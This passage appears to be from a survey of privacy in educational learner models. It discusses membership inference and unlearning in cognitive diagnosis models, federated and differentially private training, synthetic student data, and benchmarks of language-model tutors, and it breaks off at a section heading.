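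Membership inference means working out from a trained model whether a given record was in its training data. It exploits overfitting, a model's tendency to fit its training examples more closely than new ones. Suppose an attacker knows that a student answered a question correctly. The attacker guesses that the student's data were in the training set if the model gave that answer a probability of 0.95, and that they weren't if it gave 0.60. Researchers score such attacks by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

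How much a model leaks depends partly on how it stores what it has learned. Meng, Zhang and colleagues tried a simple attack of this kind on models that predict which students will fail or drop out, in *Evaluating Private Training in Educational Prediction Beyond Utility and Privacy Audit*. On two public datasets, the attack's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.51, where 0.50 is equivalent to random guessing. They caution that a stronger attack might do better, but these models apply the same weights to every student, which leaves little room for memorising one person.

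NeuralCD, Wang and colleagues' cognitive diagnosis model, stores much more about each person because it trains a separate row of numbers for every student. For an exam with 20 questions covering 11 skills, it fits 11 numbers per student to at most 20 right or wrong answers.

### What membership would reveal about a student

An attacker must already know who the student is, and usually some of the student's answers, and learns only that the student's data helped train the model. Meng and colleagues note that this could strengthen a link between the student and something sensitive, such as academic difficulty or receiving support. For example, if a company trained a model only on pupils in a remedial reading programme, learning that a pupil's data was used would reveal that the pupil was in the programme. The same finding would reveal almost nothing if the company had trained the model on everyone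 who sat a state exam.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, argue that such attacks are usually a weak threat in practice. One reason is that most people are not in any given training set. The share of an attack's positive guesses that are correct is:

precision = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

Here p is the share of people who are in the training set, TPR is the share of them the attack finds, and FPR is the share of everyone else it wrongly flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pupils are in the training set, and an attack finds 80 of them but also flags 90 of the other 900. Fewer than half of the 170 pupils it flags are in the training set, so any of them can plausibly deny being in it. Jebreel and colleagues require a precision of 95%, which would allow only four false alarms here. Their review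 covers general classifiers and does not examine learner models.

A regulator or a parent could also use the technique protectively, to check whether a company trained a model on children's data without permission.

### The P-MIA audit

In *P-MIA*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of membership inference against cognitive diagnosis models. Learning platforms commonly show a student's mastery of each skill in a radar chart, which plots the model's list of mastery estimates, called the knowledge-state vector. The researchers used image-processing software to recover these estimates from the charts with an average error of 0.01 to 0.03.

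The audit covered three models and three sets of exam answers. Math1 and Math2 come from high-school mathematics exams taken by 4,209 and 3,911 students, and FrcSub comes from a fractions test taken by 536 middle-school pupils. One attack used the model's predicted probability for an answer and whether the answer was right. Another also used the student's profile. These are the AUCs when 5% of students served as the members to detect:

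| Model and data | Predictions only | Predictions and profile |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralCD, Math1 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| NeuralCD, Math2 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| NeuralCD, FrcSub | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| KSCD, Math1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| KSCD, FrcSub | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| KaNCD, Math1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| KaNCD, FrcSub | 0.73 | 0.93 |

The paper's Math2 results for KSCD and KaNCD are identical to four decimal places, probably because of a copying error, so they are unreliable.

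When Hou and colleagues removed the profile from the stronger attack's inputs, its AUC for NeuralCD on Math1 fell from 1.00 to 0.71. The different kinds of classifier behind the two columns therefore do not explain the gap between them.

### Why the attack may have been easy

NeuralCD adjusts a student's profile using only that student's own answers. Hou and colleagues kept the non-members' data out of training, as such a test requires, but their appendix describes no later step for fitting these students' profiles. The non-members' profiles were therefore probably still at their starting values. If so, the attack only had to distinguish fitted profiles from unfitted ones.

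*PrivacyCD* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, supports this reading. On Math1 and Math2, its radar charts for students whose data a model was never trained on are small and close to average on every skill, while those for students in the training data are larger and more irregular.

A working platform would have little reason to display a profile that has not been fitted to the student's data. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) write in *Inductive Cognitive Diagnosis for Fast Student Learning* that most cognitive diagnosis models need retraining before they can assess a new student. On a platform that uses such a model, every student with a meaningful profile is already in the training data, so anyone who saw the profile could infer this without attacking the model.

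Liu and colleagues propose a model that computes a new student's profile from their answers without retraining. *Embedding Enhancement via Fine-Tuned Language Models for Learner-Item Cognitive Modeling* (2026) calls this setting inductive cognitive diagnosis. Members and non-members would then both have real profiles, so an attack would have to find a subtler difference between them. P-MIA's tests did not include such a model.

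The test may also have reused data from the attack's training. Hou and colleagues write in the main text that they tested the attack on different samples from those used to train it, but their appendix lists the same set of answers as the examples of members for both training and testing. All of a student's answers come with the same profile, so the attack could have relied on profiles that were already labelled "member" in its training data.

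The audit shows that fitted profiles are easy to recognise under these conditions, but it does not reliably estimate the risk on a live platform. Hou and colleagues also tested the attack on roughly equal numbers of members and non-members, and did not report how many false alarms it would raise in a more realistic mix.

### Machine unlearning

European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, but deleting a student's records from a database leaves the trained model unchanged. Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen records from the model without fully retraining it. Researchers judge its success by how closely the result matches a model retrained from scratch on the remaining data.

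Exact unlearning methods still require retraining, but less of it. One of them, SISA, divides the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each. When a student asks for their data to be erased, the developer retrains only the model that used it. The drawback is that the developer has to store and combine many models.

Approximate methods edit the trained model directly. Gradient ascent runs training in reverse for a few steps, which makes the model worse at predicting the answers it should forget. Other methods estimate how much each parameter depends on the data to be forgotten and change those that depend on it most. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning.

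Researchers often use membership inference to check whether unlearning has worked. If it has, an attack should not be able to distinguish the forgotten students from students the model never saw. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that such audits typically assume a powerful attacker with extensive knowledge of the model. An attack that would be unrealistic on a live platform can therefore still be useful as an audit.

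### PrivacyCD's hierarchical method

PrivacyCD adapts unlearning to cognitive diagnosis. The difficulty is that estimates of a single parameter's importance are noisy, so a developer may damage parameters that the remaining students need. Hou and colleagues correct each estimate with the average for its layer, meaning the part of the network it belongs to:

1. For each parameter, measure its importance to the forgotten data (F) and to the remaining data (R). Importance is the average squared gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the parameter would affect the model's error.
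2. Move F towards the layer's average, L: F′ = (1 − β)F + βL.
3. Select the parameter if F′ is greater than αR.
4. Shrink each selected parameter: new value = old value × (1 − λ × min(F′/R, 1)).

Suppose a parameter has F = 4 and R = 3, and its layer's average is 2. With α at 1.3, the cut-off is 3.9, so without smoothing the method would select the parameter. With β at 0.1, smoothing lowers F to F′ = 3.8, which is below the cut-off, so the method does not select it.

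In the paper's experiments, the last step shrinks all selected parameters by the same proportion, λ, although the paper describes it as shrinking them according to their importance. Every value of α tested was at least 1.3, so F′/R is above 1 for every selected parameter, and the formula caps it at 1.

The table gives the results for forgetting 5% of students. "Attack" is the AUC of membership inference and should be close to the retrained model's. "Answers" is the AUC for predicting the remaining students' answers and should stay high. The paper does not report "Answers" for the retrained model.

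| Method | Math1: attack | Math1: answers | Math2: attack | Math2: answers | FrcSub: attack | FrcSub: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.783 | 0.787 | 0.598 | 0.798 | 0.727 | 0.863 |
| Full retraining | 0.488 | – | 0.503 | – | 0.532 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.742 | 0.787 | 0.584 | 0.798 | 0.700 | 0.863 |
| Importance, no smoothing | 0.565 | 0.787 | 0.536 | 0.794 | 0.396 | 0.857 |
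| PrivacyCD | 0.544 | 0.787 | 0.504 | 0.798 | 0.538 | 0.793 |

On both high-school exams, PrivacyCD came closer to the retrained model than the same approach without smoothing, and predictions for the remaining students were as good as before. It was also faster than retraining, taking 76% less time on Math1 and 94% less on Math2.

On the smaller FrcSub dataset, the method worked well against the attack, but accuracy for the remaining students fell from 80% to 64%. This contradicts the paper's claim that its method loses the least accuracy on every dataset. The method also worked less well on other models. For KSCD on Math1, for example, the attack's AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.76.

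These tests always removed students in groups. The smallest group on Math1 was 1% of the students, or about 42, but real erasure requests may come from one family at a time.

### When the audit includes the profile

The attack in the PrivacyCD tests used only the model's predictions. In the P-MIA paper, Hou and colleagues also audited unlearning with an attack that used the profile as well. They tested three general-purpose methods: Amnesiac, which uses gradient ascent, and L-CODEC and SSD, which estimate parameter importance in different ways. The table shows the attack's AUC after each method.

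| Unlearning method | NeuralCD, Math2: predictions only | NeuralCD, Math2: with profile | KaNCD, Math1: predictions only | KaNCD, Math1: with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Amnesiac | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| L-CODEC | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| SSD | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

After SSD was applied to NeuralCD, the attack still identified the forgotten students almost perfectly when it used the profile as well as the predictions. An auditor who looked only at the predictions would conclude that SSD had removed much of the trace. SSD did work on KaNCD, so approximate unlearning does not always fail.

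SSD's failure on NeuralCD may come from shrinking stored numbers instead of resetting them. NeuralCD converts each stored number into a mastery estimate between 0 and 1. A stored value of 2 becomes 0.88, and −1 becomes 0.27. If unlearning shrinks both stored values by 80%, the strongest setting tried, the estimates become 0.60 and 0.45. They are closer together, but they still show which skill the student was better at.

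PrivacyCD's method also shrinks parameters, and neither paper tests it against the profile attack. PrivacyCD's only evidence about profiles is a set of example charts. On Math1 and Math2, the forgotten students' charts closely match those from the retrained model. On FrcSub some do not, and the paper suggests that its own charts may be more stable and less biased than the retrained model's. That argument drops the paper's own standard, which was to match retraining.

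Both papers omit the obvious alternative of resetting the forgotten student's row to its starting values or deleting it. This would take almost no time and remove the stored profile completely, but the student's answers would still have a small influence on the parameters that all students share, such as the difficulty of each question. Comparing this approach with the more elaborate methods would show how much of the leak comes from the student's own row. If nearly all of it does, a platform that deletes the profile along with the account has already dealt with most of the problem.

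An attack AUC below 0.5 does not prove that unlearning worked, because an attacker could reverse every guess. When L-CODEC was used to remove 1% of the FrcSub students from KaNCD, one profile attack had an AUC of 0.17, which would become 0.83 if the guesses were reversed. Only about five students were forgotten in that test, so chance may explain the result. However, the paper treats another score below 0.5, 0.37, as a sign that unlearning had completely defeated the attack.

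There is also little evidence. Yu and colleagues' survey of trustworthy AI in education cites one privacy attack, P-MIA, and two studies of unlearning, PrivacyCD and a proposed system architecture.

### The readable profile is also what leaks

Researchers designed these profiles to be easy to read. Wang and colleagues wanted numbers clear enough to guide students' self-assessment, and Liu and colleagues note that quick results also help teachers give tailored advice. This also means that anyone who obtains a student's chart, not just the teacher, can easily see that the student needs help with fractions, for example.

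For most students, this direct disclosure probably matters more than membership inference. Someone who has the chart already knows which skills the student lacks. Learning that the student's answers also helped train the model adds little, unless the training set is sensitive. Unlearning does not prevent this disclosure, because a current student wants an accurate profile and the model must keep the data the profile is based on.

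Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) avoids part of the conflict because the trained model stores no row for each student. But its shared weights may still retain traces of the training data, and a teacher can't read its unlabelled summary of a student. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) is readable, and it has little capacity to memorise any one student because it shares its few parameters across all students, but its reports still reveal what a student knows.

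### Coarser displays and restricted access

A platform could report its estimates in less detail. In the earlier BKT example, each of the four possible estimates after two exercises (0.96, 0.58, 0.45 and 0.13) revealed both answers. If a report showed only "low" below 0.4, "medium" up to 0.8 and "high" above that, the two middle estimates would both appear as "medium". A reader could then tell that one answer was wrong but not which one, though "high" and "low" would still reveal two right or two wrong answers. A teacher deciding whom to help would lose very little useful information.

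Broad categories might protect less against membership inference. If the attack mainly detects unfitted profiles, it could still work, because those profiles would show "medium" on every skill while fitted profiles would include highs and lows. The P-MIA study did not test categories, rounding or added noise, so we can't tell from its results how coarse a display would have to be to prevent the attack.

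The platform could also limit access to the profile, which a student and the student's teachers need but classmates and outside software usually don't. P-MIA's attacks also require the predicted probability for a chosen student and question. The platform has no need to show anyone these probabilities and could hide them without taking anything useful away from teachers, but Hou and colleagues did not test whether an attack could work with the profile alone.

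The comparison without the profile came closest to testing an access limit. The attack became much weaker, but its AUC of 0.71 for NeuralCD on Math1 was still well above chance. Hiding the chart from everyone would also prevent students and teachers from using it. Differential privacy instead limits, during training, how much any one student's data can affect the model.

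## Can a learner model be trained without exposing student records?

Developers who share or pool student records usually remove the names first, but someone who already knows a little about a student may still find their record. So researchers have tried keeping the records where they are, adding noise, and replacing real students' records with artificial ones.

### Why removing names is not enough

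A linkage attack combines an anonymised dataset with outside knowledge to identify someone in it. Suppose a platform replaces each name with a random number, and a classmate with access to the data knows that one pupil joined in January and was ill for the second week of March. If only one record fits, the classmate can read every answer that pupil gave.

A common defence, k-anonymity, alters the data until each record matches at least k − 1 others on characteristics such as age and region. Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, report that such methods have proved vulnerable to linkage attacks. They cite a 2021 study by Yacobson and others in which machine learning exposed de-identified student data.

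Collecting records in one place also creates a simpler risk of theft. According to Liu and colleagues, the software company Illuminate Education failed to protect the personal information of about 820,000 current and former students. They describe this as a linkage attack, but the headline of the news report they cite calls it a data breach. An intruder who reaches a company's files can read any names in them without linking the records to other data. The 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer program, affected more than 800 educational institutions and leaked nearly 1.7 million records.

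### Federated learning, round by round

In federated learning, the records stay with "clients", which can be schools or students' own devices. The standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), repeats four steps:

1. A server sends the current model to a sample of clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own records.
3. The client sends back the changed weights but not the records.
4. The server averages the weights, and clients with more training examples count for more.

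If client k has nₖ of the n examples in a round and returns the weight wₖ, the new weight is:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

For instance, if a client with 30 examples returns 0.62 and one with 10 returns 0.42, the new weight is 0.57.

*Privacy-Preserving Personalization in Education* (Tertulino and Almeida, 2025) measures how much predictive performance is lost when a network is trained with each of 1,159 ASSISTments students as a separate client instead of on their pooled records. Both versions predicted whether a student would get at least 70% of answers right on a skill in the last fifth of the student's record. The revised results, dated November 2026, replace earlier ones in which the inputs partly contained the outcome.

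| | Pooled records | Federated |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across all students | 0.788 | 0.777 |
| Average AUC within each student | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Share of cases predicted as mastered (actual share 64%) | 72% | 77% |

Overall AUC fell by about 0.01 (plausible range 0.004 to 0.019). To choose a student's next skill, a tutor needs only the ranking of skills for that student, which hardly changed. The two versions ranked the same skill first for 89% of students. The last row matters more for mastery learning, because a tutor using the default cut-off of 0.5 would move students on too early. Tertulino and Almeida recommend setting the cut-off on separate data or using only the rankings.

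Federated training also needs its own settings. With settings from a preliminary study, the network reached an AUC of 0.775 when trained on pooled records but only 0.630 when federated. That drop is 13 times as large as the drop with settings suited to federated training.

The network held 32 numbers for each student, meant to capture individual traits, but federated averaging barely trained them. A student took part in about one round in ten, and the server averaged that student's update with more than 100 others that contained nothing about the student. In a test without weight decay (a technique that shrinks weights during training), these numbers moved by only 0.01 in 1,000 rounds, from a starting size of 5.6. Averaging each student's numbers only over that student's own updates did train them, but predictions did not improve; the typical student had nine training examples.

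A much simpler model, logistic regression on three summary statistics, scored almost the same with federated training as without it (0.779 against 0.780). But it ranked each student's skills less well than the network did, with an average AUC of 0.720.

Federated learning with each student as a client would not help every platform. ASSISTments marks answers on a central server, so that server already holds the student records. Federated learning would protect these records only if marking and storage moved to each student's device. Otherwise, a platform could use schools as the clients.

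### Schools as clients

*Federated Item Response Models* (Zhou, Luo and Ji, 2026) takes the second approach. Its method, FedIRT, estimates each test question's difficulty, how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker students, and each school's average level. Schools send a server gradients, which show how to change the shared estimates to better fit their students' answers. The server adds the gradients together. This gives the same gradient as pooling the data would, because the measure of fit for all schools is the sum of the measures for each school.

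In simulations with ten schools and ten questions, FedIRT's estimates were almost identical to those from standard software that had all the data in one place. Fitting a separate model at each school and averaging the results was much less accurate. With 50 students per school, the squared errors from averaging were often 10 to 100 times as large as FedIRT's.

Knowledge tracing has federated versions too. Yu and colleagues describe FDKT, published by Wu and others in 2021, as a response to the scarcity and uneven quality of schools' data. FDKT accounts for data quality during local training and combines the schools' models in a hierarchy. *Federated Code-Aware Knowledge Tracing for Privacy-Preserving Student Performance Forecasting*, by Hridi and others, in the 2026 proceedings of the Educational Data Mining conference, extends federated knowledge tracing to programming.

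### What shared updates can still reveal

An update can reveal the answers behind it. In FedIRT, one student's contribution to the gradient for a question's difficulty is:

−α(x − p)

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the model's estimated chance of a right answer, and α is how sharply the question separates students. If α is 1 and p is 0.6, a right answer gives −0.4 and a wrong one gives +0.6. If only one student at a school took the test, the signs would therefore reveal every answer. With 300 test-takers, the school would reveal only roughly how many students got each question right.

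Secure aggregation reduces this risk by letting the server see only the total of all clients' updates. But when only one client changes a number, the total reveals that change exactly. Tertulino and Almeida point out that this applies to the 32 numbers for each student. The server also sends the whole table of these numbers to every client in the sample. These numbers resemble the stored profiles that made cognitive diagnosis models easy to attack in the P-MIA study.

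The simple solution here is to remove the students' numbers, which left the federated network's AUC at 0.777. A platform that needs the numbers could keep them on the student's device. Neither change stops membership inference against the finished model, because federation changes where the model is trained without changing what it retains from the training data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. A randomised calculation M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's data, and any set of results T:

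P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ T)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Including a student's data can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely when ε = 0.1, and at most 2.7 times as likely when ε = 1. Liu and colleagues cite guidance that values up to 1 give strong protection and values from 1 to 10 give a reasonable balance between protection and accuracy. But at ε = 10 the limit is about 22,000 times, so the guarantee is very weak, even if the system leaks far less in practice.

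The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution. The average size of the noise is the most one person can change the count, divided by ε. One student can change a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the released count is off by 10 on average.

Differential privacy can't protect a tutor's estimate of an individual student, because the estimate has to respond to that student's answers. It suits values calculated from many students' data, such as the guess and slip rates in Bayesian knowledge tracing or a published table of results.

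### Why noise is harder on small groups

Suppose a school reports how many students have mastered fractions, and 60% have done so in both a group of 20 and a group of 2,000.

| | Group of 20 | Group of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True count | 12 (60%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Released count, 10 too low | 2 (10%) | 1,190 (59.5%) |
| Released count, 10 too high | 22 (110%) | 1,210 (60.5%) |

The error exceeds 10 in more than a third of releases, so the figure for the small group is too unreliable to use. The noise can raise or lower a count, so it doesn't favour either group on average. But a school that uses these figures to plan extra lessons could badly misjudge what the small group needs while planning well for the large one.

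Reporting on several skills makes the problem worse, because the privacy losses add up. To publish counts for ten skills with a total ε of 0.1, the school could give each count an ε of 0.01. Each count would then be off by 100 on average.

Noise also makes unfairness harder to find. One ethnic group in the audit of the MATHia tutor had only 14 members, so an error of 10 would hide almost anything about them. To limit this problem, a school could choose a larger ε, publish fewer figures or combine its counts with those of other schools. Liu and colleagues warn that differential privacy can perform badly with fewer than 50 records, and most single classes have fewer than that.

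The noise can also affect the model itself. Zhou and colleagues tested a differentially private version of FedIRT that clips each student's gradient to a maximum length before the server adds noise to the total. With a limit of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size. Students and schools must still trust the server, because it has access to the exact total before it adds the noise.

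In the simulations, this version made its largest errors with 50 students per school and came close to matching ordinary FedIRT with 300. Because every school in a simulation had the same number of students, the results show that noise harms small samples but not how it affects a small group within a large dataset.

The researchers also used real answers from 50 schools in TIMSS, an international assessment, with about six to eight students per school. The private version gave similar estimates of most schools' levels but moved the highest and lowest estimates slightly towards the average.

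Clipping can also make the estimates less sensitive to extreme records. When Zhou and colleagues added simulated students who got everything right or everything wrong, the private version's estimates worsened less than those of ordinary FedIRT. The researchers treat such records as contamination, for example from guessing or copying. But some students really can't answer any of the questions, and clipping can reduce their influence too.

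### DEFLA: noise at three stages

Liu and colleagues present DEFLA, a seven-step guide to using differential privacy with student data. It runs from identifying the threat to explaining the protection to students. They tested it on OULAD, the Open University dataset, using logistic regression to predict whether students would pass a course. They added noise at one of three stages and varied the privacy parameter ε from 0.01 to 10,000.

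Leakage here is the share of members that a membership inference attack correctly flagged minus the share of non-members it wrongly flagged. Zero means the attack did no better than chance, and 1 means it separated members from non-members perfectly.

| Where the noise goes | Loss of accuracy | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Students' data, before training | Lowest of the three | Lowest peak, and below zero when ε exceeded 0.1 |
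| Training process | Worst overall, steady only above ε = 10 | 0.02 at the smallest ε, then around zero |
| Model's predictions | Highest at the smallest ε, then falling almost to zero | Rose to 0.02 by ε = 1, then stayed there |

Liu and colleagues judged that adding noise to the predictions at ε = 0.1 was the best compromise, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the data reduced accuracy the least, whereas earlier research had found the smallest loss when noise was added later in the process. Liu and colleagues suggest that features of this dataset may explain the difference.

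The test is weak evidence of how well the noise protects students, because there was little leakage to prevent. At ε = 10,000 there is practically no noise, yet the attack still did little better than chance. A leakage of 0.02 could mean that the attack flagged 52% of members and 50% of non-members. When noise was added during training, leakage was highest where protection should have been strongest, which looks like random variation.

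Logistic regression, like the dropout models that Meng and colleagues attacked, stores no separate profile for each student. A cognitive diagnosis model would be a harder test of privacy because it estimates a skill profile for each student.

The paper also counts the members that the attack correctly identified. This count rose sharply with noise in the data, even though leakage in the noisy data was below zero. Both can be true because an attack that flags nearly everyone identifies nearly every member but also wrongly flags nearly every non-member. The count therefore does not support the paper's conclusion that anonymised data face "significant privacy threats" when there is little noise.

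Liu and colleagues report results for all students together, so the study can't show whether noise reduced accuracy more for some groups than for others. Some of the methods also took several hours on about 30,000 rows, which may be acceptable for occasional retraining but not for a tutor that must respond after each answer.

### Synthetic students

A developer can also train a model on synthetic data, which are records of students who never existed. A generator learns the patterns in real records and then produces new ones. This does not guarantee privacy, because the generator can memorise a real student's record and reproduce it almost exactly. But if the developer trains the generator with differential privacy, the synthetic records have the same privacy guarantee as the generator.

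According to Liu and colleagues, earlier studies found synthetic education data nearly as useful as real data. Two of the studies they cite found that differentially private synthetic data was more useful than records altered by adding noise or grouping values into ranges.

The usefulness of synthetic records depends on how well the generator captures the patterns that matter. Suppose weaker readers slip more often on wordy questions, but the real data include only 20 such students. The generator may give synthetic weaker readers the same slip rate as everyone else. A learner model trained on those records would underestimate what real weaker readers know after a wrong answer, as in the earlier example. An audit that used the same synthetic records would miss this error, because the generator had removed the difference. Developers therefore need to test the finished model on real students'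 records, under controlled access.

*Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, in the 2026 Educational Data Mining proceedings, uses a copula, a statistical tool that models the dependence between variables separately from the distribution of each one.

### FedCD: federated training and fairness between schools

Federated averaging can fail badly at schools that differ from the rest. *FedCD* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with NeuralCD on ASSISTments data from 21 schools. The last column below, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the accuracy of always predicting the more common result at each school.

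| School | Share of right answers | Accuracy of FedAvg | Accuracy of always predicting the more common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 1 | 57% | 62% | 57% |
| 9 | 29% | 35% | 71% |
| 19 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 20 | 38% | 41% | 62% |

At most of these schools, FedAvg's accuracy is close to the share of correct answers, which suggests it predicted success for nearly everyone. At School 9, where most answers were wrong, FedAvg did far worse than a rule that always predicted failure. A tutor relying on it there could stop practice much too early.

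FedCD shares only the numbers that describe each exercise, such as its difficulty. Students' profiles stay at the school, along with the part of the network that turns proficiency into a prediction. The server also gives more weight to schools where the model makes larger errors:

weight of school t = e^(γLₜ) / Σ e^(γLⱼ)

L is a school's error, and γ is 0.1 in the main tests. If L is the average error per answer, schools get nearly equal weights, since errors of 0.5 and 0.8 give weights of 49% and 51%. The printed formula instead uses the total error over all of a school's answers, which would give nearly all the weight to one school, usually a large one. The software probably uses averages.

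Comparing versions of the method shows where the gains came from on ASSISTments 2009:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| FedAvg, everything shared | 0.672 |
| Student profiles stay at the school | 0.719 |
| Prediction network stays too | 0.732 |
| Full FedCD, with error-based weights | 0.742 |

Two-thirds of the improvement came from no longer averaging students' profiles with those of schools they had never attended. Tertulino and Almeida found the same weakness in federated averaging when each student was a client. The error-based weights are less reliable, and on the 2012 data they lowered AUC from 0.714 to 0.704.

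Yang and colleagues measured fairness as the gap between schools with above-average accuracy and those with below-average accuracy. The gap fell from 0.167 with FedAvg to 0.084 with FedCD, and overall accuracy rose from 0.680 to 0.720. F2MF, an existing fairness-aware federated method, reduced the gap only to 0.158.

This is fairness between schools. The study did not compare girls with boys or poorer pupils with others, and a model can be equally accurate at every school while being less accurate for one of these groups within each school. Local prediction networks may also make profiles harder to compare, because a proficiency of 0.7 can mean different chances of success at different schools. FedIRT avoids this by estimating every question on one common scale.

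Yang and colleagues also tried adding noise to the exercise numbers before each school sent them. As the noise strength rose from 0.1 to 0.5, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 68.1% and AUC from 0.730 to 0.695. They report the noise strength rather than ε, and the noise gives no differential privacy guarantee because the method they describe does not limit how far one student's answers can change the numbers. They did not measure the gap between schools with the noise added, so it is unclear how much of FedCD's gain in fairness would remain.

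## Which of these measures carry over to tutors built on language models?

Most of the techniques described so far change how developers train a learner model or what it stores about each student. They don't transfer easily to a tutor that consists only of a language model, because such a tutor keeps no mastery estimate that a developer could constrain or audit. Students write to it in free text, which may contain personal details that a log of right and wrong answers would not. Another company has usually trained the model, so a school can change its instructions but not its weights.

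Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, examined 88 studies of conversational tutors. Only 20 included an explicit model of the learner, and 14 used it to choose the tutor's next action. What a developer can do about the rest depends on who controls the language model:

| Measure | Model run by another company | Model the developer trains and runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed update rules, as in BKT | Only in a separate learner model | Only in a separate learner model |
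| Reweighting, adversarial training | No | Yes |
| Comparing results between groups | Yes | Yes |
| Unlearning a student's records | Only if the company does it | Yes, for the developer's own training data |
| Federated training | No | Yes |
| Keeping student data in the school | Partly | Yes |

### Can a language model track what a student knows?

In December 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues compared deep knowledge tracing (DKT) with Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. They tested both on 724 ASSISTments students whose answers they did not use in training. They tested the language model as released and after fine-tuning, which trained it further on other students' answer records.

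| Model | AUC | Updates in the wrong direction | Average change between attempts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | 0.83 | 41% | 0.11 | 51 seconds |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 45% | 0.29 | 198 hours |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 50% | 0.12 | – |

DKT predicted best and needed far less computing. The paper calls DKT's updates "directionally correct", although 41% of them went the wrong way. The unmodified language model did no better than chance at updating in the right direction.

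The gap between the fine-tuned model and DKT was wider late in a student's record than early on, although the paper stresses the fine-tuned model's early errors. Among students with steady results, the fine-tuned model mispredicted 25% of answers in the last part of the record, compared with 12% for DKT. This suggests that the language model made poor use of a long history.

The comparison also left out the text of the questions, which is the information language models handle best. The prompts gave skill names and question numbers instead. Hooshyar and colleagues cite a study by Li and others in which GPT-4 and another large model, given richer text, matched deep knowledge tracing models at predicting the next answer.

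Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, did include the question text. They tested models on data from 1,600 students and estimated the yearly cost of making 40 predictions for each of 100,000 students.

| Model | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| SAKT | 72.7% | under $2 |
| DKT | 71.8% | under $2 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 71.0% | $11,991 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.5% | $1,230 |
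| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.6% | $24,741 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | $2,322 |

Always predicting a right answer would also have scored 66.5%, so none of the three models that were only prompted beat that rule. Accuracy is a harsh measure here because it penalises a model that has no information about how often students succeed. On the F1 score, which the paper averages over right and wrong answers, GPT-4o mini reached 0.58, while always predicting success would score 0.40. The model's predictions therefore reflected some information about the students, though less than those of DKT, which scored 0.65.

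Fine-tuning brought a very small language model within a point of DKT's accuracy. Training on students' answers seems to matter more than the type of network. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) supports this with results from four larger models without such training. Their AUCs ranged from 0.51 to 0.56, and the best of them, GPT-OSS-120B, was right 56% of the time on data where always predicting success would score 51%.

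All these language models date from 2024 or 2025, and several are cheap versions of larger ones, so the results don't establish what the strongest models of 2026 can do. A newer model might close the gap, but *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* argues that any such model must perform well on the standard task of predicting the next answer. It also may not do much better than DKT. Bhattacharyya and colleagues built a third specialised model that also used the text of questions and common misconceptions, and it reached 72.8%, almost the same as SAKT. Much of the remaining error may come from luck and carelessness that no model can predict.

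### Do the replies depend on the student?

A tutor could predict answers badly and still respond well to the mistake in front of it. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 situations from Lynnette, a tutor for solving equations. Each prompt described the problem and the student's progress. The researchers then removed one piece of information at a time:

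- the student's correct steps
- the student's incorrect steps
- the next step that Lynnette suggested
- the skills involved
- the hints already shown

The researchers gave all the versions to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, which produced 1,350 replies. They used software to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how much the numbers changed when a piece of information was missing. Only one of the 15 combinations of model and missing information showed a significant change. Llama 3 70B replied differently when the student's incorrect steps were missing (p = 0.035).

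However, the test was hard to pass. As the paper describes it, the researchers compared each change with the distance between randomly paired replies, nearly all from different situations. To pass, a model had to change its reply more when a hint was removed than when the situation changed. In 12 of the 15 cases, the reply changed less than that. A model could make small, useful adjustments and still fail. Some of the information was also redundant, since a model that can solve the equation can work out the next step.

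None of the three models showed a detectable response to skill labels. This result still matters, because a learner model would supply such labels.

### Teaching rules in the prompt

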